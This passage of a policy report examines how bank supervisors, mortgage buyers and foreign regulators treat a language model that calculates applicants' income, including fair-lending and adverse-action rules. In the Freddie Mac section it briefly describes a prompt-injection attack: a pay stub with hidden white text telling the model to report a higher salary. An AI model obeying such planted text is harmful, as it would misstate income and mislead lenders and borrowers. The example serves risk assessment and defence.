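Adapting the principles can mean more work or less. A yearly review makes little sense for a model that the vendor updates every few months, which is a reason to test more often. The model can also give different outputs for the same file, which is a reason to run the file several times. But a bank could also use the flexibility to let the team that wrote the prompt do all the testing. The 2011 guidance expressed scepticism about that arrangement. The OCC leans the same way for important uses, suggesting that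 higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation", but leaves the question open for less important ones.

### How risky is the income reader?

The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, in which controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much agency the AI has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

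Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could go into the classification. The table applies them to the income reader, assuming it comes from a vendor and its figure goes straight into the debt-to-income ratio.

| Factor | Income reader | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decision consequence | A wrong figure can turn a refusal into an approval, or the reverse | Raises |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct before closing, hard afterwards | Depends on when someone notices |
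| Customer and financial impact | Small for the bank on one loan, large for the applicant | Raises |
| Autonomy | Takes no action, but nobody checks the number | Raises |
| Data sensitivity | Pay stubs, tax forms and bank statements | Raises |
| Explainability | The weights are opaque, but anyone can compare the figure with the page | Lowers |
| Provenance | An outside company built it and can update it | Raises |
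| Permission scope | Reads documents and fills in one field | Lowers |
| Interdependencies | The ratio, the scorecard, the credit memo and any agent all use its figure | Raises |

Banks and examiners could weigh these factors differently, but the income reader clearly carries more risk than a tool that edits internal emails and less than an agent that can approve a loan without review. The bank can lower the risk most easily by having a person check the income figure, which reduces the tool's autonomy and makes errors more likely to be corrected early.

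The exercise also brings back two things that the 2026 guidance leaves out. One is harm to the applicant. The OCC's factors include the impact on customers, so the framework gives examiners a reason to ask about applicants who qualified but were refused.

The other is the averaging code. The OCC's framework classifies *uses* instead of labeling each piece of software a model or non-model. An examiner reviewing how the bank uses AI to determine income would naturally follow the figure from the employment form through the averaging code to the ratio. The overtime error would be somewhere along that path, whichever piece caused it.

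### What it means to set no expectations

The OCC says the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Banks are "not expected" even to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners also shouldn't treat SI as a separate category of risk. The overtime error would count as an operational failure and possibly as a credit or compliance problem, and the bank would manage it as such.

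The wording is similarly cautious, since almost everything in the framework is something that a bank "may" do. Oddly, banks aren't required to define a separate AI risk appetite (how much risk from AI they will accept), yet in its discussion of governance the OCC suggests that the board and senior management may establish one.

A bank with an examination coming up still has good reason to consider the list of topics. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that, despite the disclaimers, the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. The American Banker contributor cites this finding as a warning that a document's label doesn't settle how much weight it carries.

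The precedent is imperfect because the 2011 text set out what banks should do, while the new framework lists what examiners might consider. The more likely problem is that cautious banks will treat suggestions as requirements. The OCC has already had to tell community banks that its old guidance didn't require annual validation, and a small bank could similarly treat the framework's sixteen components as a mandatory checklist, even for a tool that summarizes meeting notes. The OCC has tried to prevent this by telling examiners to tailor their work to a bank's size and the materiality of each use. It also plans to update the framework regularly in response to feedback.

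### What state examiners use

The OCC does not supervise most US banks because they have state charters. A state agency examines these banks along with their federal supervisor. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the national organization of these agencies, released its own AI supervisory framework. It lists questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may apply. The framework covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State examiners had a guide to generative AI seven weeks before the OCC's examiners did.

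The 79% figure overstates the states' share of lending, because state banks tend to be small. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 state banks with $8.38 trillion in assets, 33% of the industry's total. The average is about $2.4 billion per bank, far below the $30 billion threshold in the 2026 guidance. The federal guidance is therefore mostly irrelevant to a typical state bank, even for its scorecards, and the state guide may be the most specific document an examiner brings.

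The state guide also covers lenders that the federal guidance never covered. The CSBS release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes a resource for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, which include mortgage companies that aren't part of a bank. If such a company uses an income reader, a state examiner can now work from a common set of questions about it. Previously, the main outside pressure on the company came from its contracts with the investors who buy its loans.

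The guide's effect will vary by state, since CSBS can publish a resource but the state agencies conduct the examinations. Early signs suggest the agencies are adopting it. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by mid-November, state regulators were moving AI oversight into routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document their use of AI. The OCC avoids the word "expectations" for its own framework, so a state bank may face stricter documentation demands than a much larger national bank.

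### What federal regulators have been asking

Press reports have revealed some of what the federal agencies ask. In June 2026, The Financial Express carried a report that US bank regulators were stepping up their scrutiny of AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters story from October, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models.

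Three sources said regulators wanted to know whether banks use technology developed in China, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

The regulators were concerned that a cyberattack or a rogue agent could threaten a bank or the financial system, and none of the reported questions is about whether a model reads a pay stub correctly. The list of questions is probably incomplete because the sources are anonymous, but it suggests where federal attention went in the autumn of 2026. The question about control applies to lending if a bank uses an agent to clear loan conditions. An examiner could ask who can stop the agent, how quickly, and how the bank would find the conditions it had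 wrongly marked as met.

### Models that belong to someone else

Many of these questions are hard for a bank to answer because another company runs the model. A bank might buy mortgage software from a firm that rents a language model from an AI developer, and the bank may have no contract with the developer.

Federal guidance on outside suppliers (third-party risk management) applies whether or not a product contains a "model", so it covers the income reader regardless of what footnote 3 excludes. The agencies' current joint guidance dates from 2023. On 11 September 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed new guidance for comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The announcement included a statement on how community banks deal with core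 service providers, the companies whose software runs a small bank's accounts.

The agencies extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), so the final version is still some way off. It will be more useful to a lender with an income reader if it encourages banks to obtain notice before a vendor switches models, and enough time to test the new model before the old one is withdrawn. A bank that learns of the switch afterwards has already used figures from an untested model in real decisions.

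The OCC's examiner framework partly replaces the vendor contingency plan that the 2026 guidance dropped. Under operational resilience, it suggests that for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend a system, keep working and recover. For the income reader, this could be as simple as having enough underwriters who can calculate overtime by hand.

### Can examiners act on what they find?

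An examiner who finds a problem can raise it informally or issue a supervisory criticism, a formal finding that the bank is supposed to correct. If the bank doesn't correct it, the agency can take enforcement action. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalized standards that make these steps harder to take. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit supervisory lookbacks. A lookback is usually a review of past transactions for errors missed at the time.

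Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies think examiners should concentrate on those risks instead of on process and documentation. A good argument for this is that examiners have limited time, and one who spends a week on missing signatures may overlook loans that are about to go bad. Banks also learn to produce documents for examiners, which can take the place of managing risk.

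But when a bank uses a language model on loan files, process and documentation are nearly all an examiner can see before the model causes harm. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 similar borrowers have overstated incomes, and the scorecard predicts about seven fewer defaults than it should. If each loan is for $250,000 and each default costs the bank $100,000, the unexpected loss is about $700,000, or 0.03% of the $2.5 billion portfolio. No reasonable examiner would call that a material financial risk. Yet a thousand files contain a false income, and some of those borrowers may have loans they can't afford.

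Errors that understate income are even less likely to qualify, because a bank that turns away people it should have approved loses only some profit. The natural remedy is a lookback, in which the bank reviews its refusals to find the people affected. The OCC's framework lists customer remediation among the topics a bank's internal AI reports may cover, but the agency's August standards make it harder for an examiner to insist on the lookback that remediation requires.

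Even with these standards, examiners keep the power to act on unlawful or unsound practices, which the law firm Davis Polk calls the "backstop" in the 2026 guidance. A bank that fails to verify income as federal law requires can't defend itself by saying that its income reader is generative. The OCC similarly notes in its framework that using SI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the federal regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the warning that these limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. The main concern there is cyberattacks, but the argument is arguably stronger for lending. A successful attack on a bank could be a material financial risk, so an examiner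 worried about one has at least a chance of meeting the standard for criticism, while small errors scattered across thousands of loans may never meet it, however long they last.

Pape reported that the state attorneys general asked Congress for legislation in September. Legislation would get around the August standards, which new guidance could not do. If Congress passed a law requiring lenders to test AI systems that affect credit decisions, a bank that skipped the test would be violating that law, and examiners could act on the violation.

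Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued on 25 September that examiners can manage with the tools they have. The OCC has since added to those tools. An examiner using the OCC's framework or the state guide can ask a bank many questions about its income reader, and those questions still use much of the old model risk vocabulary.

An examiner may have little power to require a fix when a bank's answers are bad. Suppose a national bank tells an OCC examiner that it has never checked its income reader's figures against the documents. The framework suggests that this should concern the examiner. But the 2026 guidance doesn't cover the reader, the framework sets no expectation that the bank has failed to meet, and the August standards discourage the examiner from criticizing a missing process. The examiner can recommend a test, and a sensible bank would run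 one. To require it, the examiner would probably need evidence of a broken law or a serious loss, which may not exist without the test.

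## Rules that do cover generative models

A company that buys a lender's mortgages can use its contract to require practices that an OCC examiner can only recommend. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored buyers of US home loans, have added AI provisions to their terms since late 2025. Britain, Canada and the European Union cover language models through bank supervision or general law.

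### Terms of sale at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae

Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), issued on 3 December 2025, added a governance framework for AI and machine learning to the guide that binds its sellers and servicers (the companies that collect payments after closing). The framework took effect on 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae followed on 8 April with a letter to lenders, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which took effect on 6 August. It updated the letter on 21 October, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter 26-05* (2026) set similar terms in July for lenders that finance apartment buildings.

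These terms apply to approved sellers of any size, bank or nonbank. Losing access to these two buyers could put a nonbank mortgage company out of business if it sells nearly every loan it originates. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* (2026) describes the terms as a condition of selling loans into the secondary market.

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's AI rules don't cover every mortgage. Fannie Mae's letter covers AI that a lender uses "in connection with" loans it sells to or services for Fannie Mae, and neither company buys loans above a size limit, which in most of the country is $832,750 for a single-family home in 2026. A bank that makes a $1.5 million mortgage and keeps it doesn't have to explain to either company how it calculated the borrower's income. But if the bank uses the same tool to read income on all its applications, including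 those for loans it sells to the companies, it would still have to govern that tool. Fannie Mae's letter also doesn't cover mortgage brokers, who arrange loans that other companies fund. Chrisman Commentary (2026), a mortgage industry newsletter, expects wholesale lenders to pass the duties on by adding AI provisions to their broker agreements.

Neither Fannie Mae's April letter nor Freddie Mac's guide defines AI or machine learning, according to *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026), a blog post from Ncontracts, which sells vendor management software. A lender could reasonably wonder whether an old logistic regression scorecard is machine learning, but it could hardly doubt that a language model is AI, even one that only calculates income. Freddie Mac's bulletin also lets lenders load the text of its guide into "GenAI-enabled tools", so the company evidently knew its lenders were using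 such tools.

Fannie Mae's duties are general. A lender must:

- have policies for developing, using and maintaining its AI and for measuring and managing the risks, with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year;
- follow Fannie Mae's information security rules;
- hold vendors and subcontractors to terms "no less protective" than its own;
- tell Fannie Mae promptly, on request, what types of AI it uses, why and how it uses them, and what safeguards it has.

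Freddie Mac requires more than Fannie Mae. *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, says that Fannie Mae provides "the bones of a governance program" while Freddie Mac's text is more like an operational checklist. Freddie Mac requires senior management to approve AI policies, and it requires separation of duties, monitoring for bias and declining performance, and regular internal and external audits. Lenders must also assess their systems for specific kinds of attack. Best Law Firms names two of these, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and adversarial inputs. For a model that reads income documents, an adversarial input might be a pay stub with white text on a white background that tells the model to report a higher salary.

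It is less clear that lenders must keep an inventory of their AI systems. Best Law Firms infers that both companies expect one, since a lender can't answer a request for disclosure without knowing where it uses AI. Compiling the inventory will be the hardest part for many lenders, because the AI is inside software they bought for something else. Ncontracts estimates that a mid-sized lender has two or three dozen vendors to check.

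The list is long, but much of it would not catch an income reader that divides two years of overtime by 12 instead of 24. According to Cooley, the standards for Freddie Mac's audits are NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, which are both information security standards. An auditor who follows them would ask who can log in to the income reader and how the lender protects the pay stubs, but could pass the system without recalculating any applicant's income. Freddie Mac's sample scope for lender reviews also lists the guide's AI section under "Cyber Risk". Monitoring for declining performance is more relevant, but it would miss an error that was there from the first day and never got worse.

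Written policies are also easy to buy. Mortgage FAQs (2026), a compliance consultancy's blog, advertised a set of AI policies for mortgage lenders at a discount that ended on 3 March, the day Freddie Mac's terms took effect. A lender could adopt such a set without reviewing any loan files.

### What a wrong income figure costs the lender

The older part of the contract gives lenders more reason to care about the number. When a lender sells a loan, it promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules. If the promise is false, Fannie Mae can require the lender to buy back the loan or make up the loss. For most loans, the error must be a "significant defect", which Fannie Mae defines as one that would have changed the price or made the loan unacceptable had it known the truth when it bought the loan. The defect must also relate to a listed subject, and Fannie Mae gives the borrower's income as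 an example.

By this test, the overtime error in the first applicant's file might cost the lender nothing. The true ratio of 44.8% is still below the 50% limit for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, so Fannie Mae might have bought the loan at the same price. For an applicant with the same pay but debts of $2,850 a month, the wrong income gives a ratio of 47.9% and the right one gives 51.1%. Fannie Mae would not have accepted that loan through Desktop Underwriter and can make the lender buy it back. If the balance is $300,000 and the lender can resell the loan for only 85 cents on the dollar, the error costs it $45,000.

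The lender is equally liable to the buyer for a wrong income figure whether a language model, a spreadsheet or an underwriter produced it. The averaging code, which the 2026 guidance leaves out, is therefore as much the lender's responsibility here as the model that read the form. Fannie Mae does give relief to lenders that rely on its own tools. Where Desktop Underwriter has validated an applicant's income, Fannie Mae won't enforce the lender's promise that it calculated that income accurately. Fannie Mae says a lender can get similar relief with its free Income Calculator, which handles self-employment and rental income, if the lender uses no more income than the calculator gives. Fannie Mae's *Learning Center* reports that errors in calculating and documenting these two kinds of income are consistently among the top defects that reviewers find after purchase. A lender that uses a language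 model for the calculation instead keeps a risk that it could have passed to Fannie Mae.

Freddie Mac also requires lenders to indemnify it, meaning cover its losses and liabilities, for harm arising from their use of AI. The consultancy KPMG regards this clause as the most significant (*GSE Guidance on AI*, 2025). It could matter if, for example, a group of borrowers sued Freddie Mac over loans that a lender's AI had mishandled. Fannie Mae's letter has no such clause.

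Ncontracts goes further and warns that Freddie Mac can refuse or return a loan merely because the lender can't document its AI governance, even if the tool worked. Freddie Mac could do this in principle, since the framework is part of the contract, but Ncontracts sells a solution to the problem it warns about. Fannie Mae looks unlikely to do the same for most loans, because a missing policy doesn't by itself make a loan defective.

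Records will matter more than policies in these disputes. A demand to buy back a loan can arrive long after closing, and Best Law Firms points out that vendors' systems may not keep prompts, outputs and uploaded documents by default. Without those records, the lender can't show whether the model misread the form or an employee typed in the wrong number, so it can't make the vendor cover the loss.

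Contract terms have a serious limit because they protect only the buyer of the loan. Fannie Mae loses nothing when a lender understates income. In the mortgage example, the lender wrongly refused the second applicant, so there was no loan for anyone to review or send back. A lender that responds only to the threat of repurchase would check its approvals carefully but hardly check its refusals.

### Britain: words count as output

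The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for managing model risk in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, in force since 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model starts almost word for word like the American one of 2011, but it allows the output to be qualitative as well as quantitative.

That change settles most of the doubts about whether the rules cover language models. A tool that reads income figures is a model whether or not its output counts as an "estimate", and so is a language model that drafts a credit memo. The bank must list both in its inventory, rank them by materiality and complexity, and have independent staff validate each as thoroughly as its ranking requires. A named senior executive is accountable for this work, and the same rules apply to products bought from vendors.

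The PRA also says banks should consider applying the relevant parts of its principles to fixed rules or algorithms that aren't models but are complex and materially affect decisions. The averaging code is material but hardly complex, so this probably wouldn't cover it. A validator testing the income reader as the bank uses it would still see the code's result.

The main limit of SS1/23 is that it applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It doesn't cover smaller lenders without that permission or mortgage companies that aren't banks.

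The PRA has so far chosen to apply these principles to AI rather than write new ones. In April 2024 the Bank of England and the PRA told the government that their existing framework, including the model risk principles, already addressed much of the risk from AI. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI and asked for practical guidance.

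### Canada: AI by name, from May 2027

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results, and the definition explicitly mentions AI and machine learning methods. The results can be a number, a memo or a recommendation, so even a language model that only calculates income is clearly covered.

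OSFI's idea of harm is also wider than the current American one. Model risk in E-23 includes operational and reputational consequences as well as financial ones, so a Canadian bank that wrongly refused a few hundred applicants would have a reason to treat the error as model risk even if it lost very little money.

The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and trust companies as well as banks, and has no size threshold like the American one of $30 billion. Instead, it eases the burden on small institutions through proportionality, with each institution rating its models by risk and doing more work on the riskier ones. OSFI doesn't supervise provincially regulated credit unions or many private mortgage lenders. It expects the institutions it does supervise to follow E-23 and can raise shortcomings with them, although the guideline, like the PRA's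 statement, isn't a statute.

### The European Union: it depends what the reader does

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law that regulates uses of AI by risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit scores, but not lending to companies. The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and "content" includes the output of language models.

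The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, design it for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The lender that uses it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. Breaching these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

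It is less clear than in Britain or Canada whether they would cover the income reader. The Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation.

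A model that only copies two yearly overtime figures from a form into a database performs a narrow procedural task, and its supplier has a good case for the exemption. But if overtime fell from $6,000 to $3,000 and the model chooses between $375 and $250 a month as the better forecast, it is evaluating the applicant's economic situation, which looks like profiling. If that figure went straight into a ratio limit that decides the case, the supplier would have a weak argument that the system only measures income and leaves others to judge creditworthiness. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit bureaus under data protection law, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

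A lender can also cross this line by accident. Under the Act, a company that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A lender that changes a prompt so that a tool calculates instead of copying might therefore become legally responsible for the system's design documents and accuracy testing.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it defines | Generative models | Binding? | Who is covered |
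|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 to April 2026 | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Arguably in for an income figure, out for a memo | No | Banks |
| US guidance since April 2026 | Complex quantitative methods | Out | No | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Freddie Mac terms, since March 2026 | AI and machine learning, undefined | In | Yes, by contract | Sellers and servicers, banks or not |
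| Fannie Mae terms, since August 2026 | AI and machine learning, undefined | In | Yes, by contract | Sellers and servicers, banks or not |
| Britain, SS1/23, since May 2024 | Quantitative methods with numerical or qualitative output | In | Supervisory expectation | Banks and similar firms that use their own capital models |
| Canada, E-23, from May 2027 | Methods that turn data into results, AI included by name | In | Supervisory expectation | All federally regulated financial institutions |
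| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | AI systems, with strict duties for judging individuals' creditworthiness | In if used for that purpose; a pure document reader may be exempt | Yes, with fines | Suppliers and lenders, banks or not |

### Is a broad definition workable?

The objection to a broad definition is that it creates too much work for banks. Bowman's defence of the American exclusion rests partly on this objection, and there is some evidence for it from the mortgage industry. A columnist in Chrisman Commentary wrote in August that most lenders' vendor reviews "were not built for this". Ncontracts adds that a lender and its vendors may not agree on what counts as AI, especially where a vendor markets it as a feature.

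A broad definition adds a lot of work only if every tool it covers gets the same treatment. If a lender has 30 tools that contain AI and a full validation takes three weeks, validating all of them would take 90 weeks. If only the four that affect credit decisions get a full validation, and the other 26 need half a day each to list and check, the work takes about 15 weeks. Britain and Canada both rely on this kind of ranking by risk. So does the American guidance for the models it still covers, which weakens the case for reducing the burden by excluding other models.

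In 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British firms how to regulate AI. According to the regulators' October 2023 summary, many respondents saw no use for a special regulatory definition of AI. Respondents also thought the proposed model risk principles were sufficient to cover AI, though they wanted some points clarified and worried about third-party models. They were mainly concerned about how to handle models they couldn't inspect, and a narrower definition wouldn't help with that.

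Some in the American mortgage business see the rules as a help. In National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*, Joe Sorbello of the software firm Lender Toolkit argues that specific language should reduce lenders' hesitation about AI, which comes partly from fear of breaking unclear rules. Sorbello sells underwriting software and would benefit if he is right. Cooley, which has no such interest, thinks many lenders will find the requirements familiar from their existing fair-lending governance.

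None of this evidence comes from a small bank that has had to validate a language model under a broad definition. SS1/23 covers only firms that run their own capital models, and the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac terms apply to small lenders but mostly require policies and oversight. E-23 will be a better test because from May 2027 it will apply to Canadian institutions of every size.

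## Fair lending law and the duty to explain a denial

US law against credit discrimination applies to a lender's decisions, whether an underwriter, a scorecard or a language model contributed to them. It covers lenders of every size, including the small banks and mortgage companies that the 2026 guidance leaves out. It also requires lenders to tell applicants why they were denied credit, which is difficult when a language model influenced the decision.

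### The two statutes

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. The CFPB writes the rules, known as Regulation B. They cover business and consumer credit from application to collection, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

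The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one. It protects some of the same traits as ECOA and adds disability and family status, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers. A mortgage applicant can use both statutes, but someone refused a car loan or a credit card generally has only ECOA and state law.

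### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, for example by requiring a higher credit score from women than from men. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

Suppose a lender ignores overtime pay when it calculates income. It approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from group A but only 490 of 1,000 from group B, whose members rely more on overtime. Group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's. Employment regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and some lenders use the same threshold, though credit law does not set one.

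A gap alone never made the practice illegal. Under the version of Regulation B in force until July 2026, a lender could defend the practice if it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. Suppose this lender could count overtime for anyone with a two-year history, and approvals for the two groups would rise to 720 and 640, a ratio of 89%, with no increase in defaults. The new policy would be a less discriminatory alternative, and the lender would struggle to justify the old one.

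### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact and removed it from their fair lending handbook. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims.

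The CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without changes in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, replaced Regulation B's statement that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit with a statement that ECOA doesn't provide for one.

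Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the agency rushed it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

In January 2026, HUD proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act. The repeal was still a proposal when NCLC described it in mid-2026. It would remove HUD's instructions for proving disparate impact claims, but the claims would survive because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows them.

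| Law | Loans it covers | Disparate impact in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | CFPB's rule denies that it exists; courts may disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Still available in court; HUD has proposed repealing its regulation |
| State laws | Varies by state | Available in several states |

NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026, Maryland amended its fair housing law to cover discriminatory effect.

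ECOA protects a lender that acted in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. If the plaintiffs win, a lender that relied on the new rule in the meantime may therefore still have a defence under ECOA for years afterwards. The defence doesn't extend to the Fair Housing Act or state law, so a mortgage lender would be unwise to stop testing for disparate impact.

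### Is the retreat justified?

The legal argument over whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims is about the statute's wording. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of a protected trait. The Supreme Court gave that phrase, which refers to consequences, "central importance" when it allowed disparate impact claims under that Act. ECOA only forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait. The CFPB concludes that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination, and points out that the Federal Reserve relied solely on committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977.

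Opponents reply that the Court also allowed disparate impact claims under another section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgage lending, which, like ECOA, has no wording about consequences. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if such claims didn't exist, and that ECOA has nothing similar. The 1976 Senate report also supports the opponents, since it left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims and two more have assumed it does, though with little analysis of the text.

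The CFPB's reading is plausible, but it doesn't bind the courts. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept this reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

The CFPB worries that fear of disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race or sex in designing their policies and discourages new products. Opponents noted that its proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this. Industry groups had a more concrete complaint, that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently. They also argued that lenders already want to approve everyone who will repay. That is true, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can keep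 turning away good applicants without noticing.

Language models weaken the case for the retreat. Under the new official comments to Regulation B, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it acts as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it with the intention of helping or harming people with that trait. A lender that rents a language model didn't choose its criteria and may not know what they are. If the model's recommendations left group B with a much lower approval rate, an applicant would have little hope of proving that anyone intended it. Many commenters made this point about AI-driven credit models. Researchers have tested language models for racial bias by changing only the applicant's race, but under the CFPB's reading, finding bias this way would not be enough to show that a lender broke ECOA.

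The new rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and business loans in states without their own disparate impact law. Applicants for those loans have lost the main federal claim that didn't require proof of intent, unless a court restores it.

### What a refusal notice must contain

In April, the CFPB left the rules on adverse action notices unchanged. For a consumer loan, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets them out as follows.

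1. The clock starts when the lender has all the information it normally considers. It then has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision.
2. If the application is incomplete, the lender can instead write to the applicant, list what is missing and set a reasonable deadline.
3. A refusal must be in writing. It must identify the lender and its federal regulator and include a statement about the ban on discrimination.
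4. If the notice doesn't include the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

The rules are lighter for businesses with revenue above $1 million. They get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

The lender must give the principal reasons for a denial, and can't just tell the applicant that the application failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

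A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. If an application has to pass both a scorecard and an underwriter's review, the reasons must come from the stage it failed.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose their use of a credit report and the key factors behind a credit score. These disclosures don't replace the reasons for denial that ECOA requires. A lender that denies an applicant because of missed payments must say so, even if the notice already lists what lowered the applicant's score.

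### How a scorecard produces its reasons

Lenders usually translate a scorecard's output into reason codes, short standard phrases that each correspond to an input. The official comments describe two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

The toy scorecard from the mortgage example adds 0.05 to z for each point of debt ratio above 36 and 0.8 for each late payment, and it gave the first applicant a default probability of 6.0%. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 5%, people who barely pass average a debt ratio of 41 and one late payment, and all applicants average a ratio of 38 and 0.3 late payments. A higher z means more risk, so the reasons for denial are the factors on which the applicant is furthest above the average.

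| | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's contribution to z | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Average for all applicants | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.56 |

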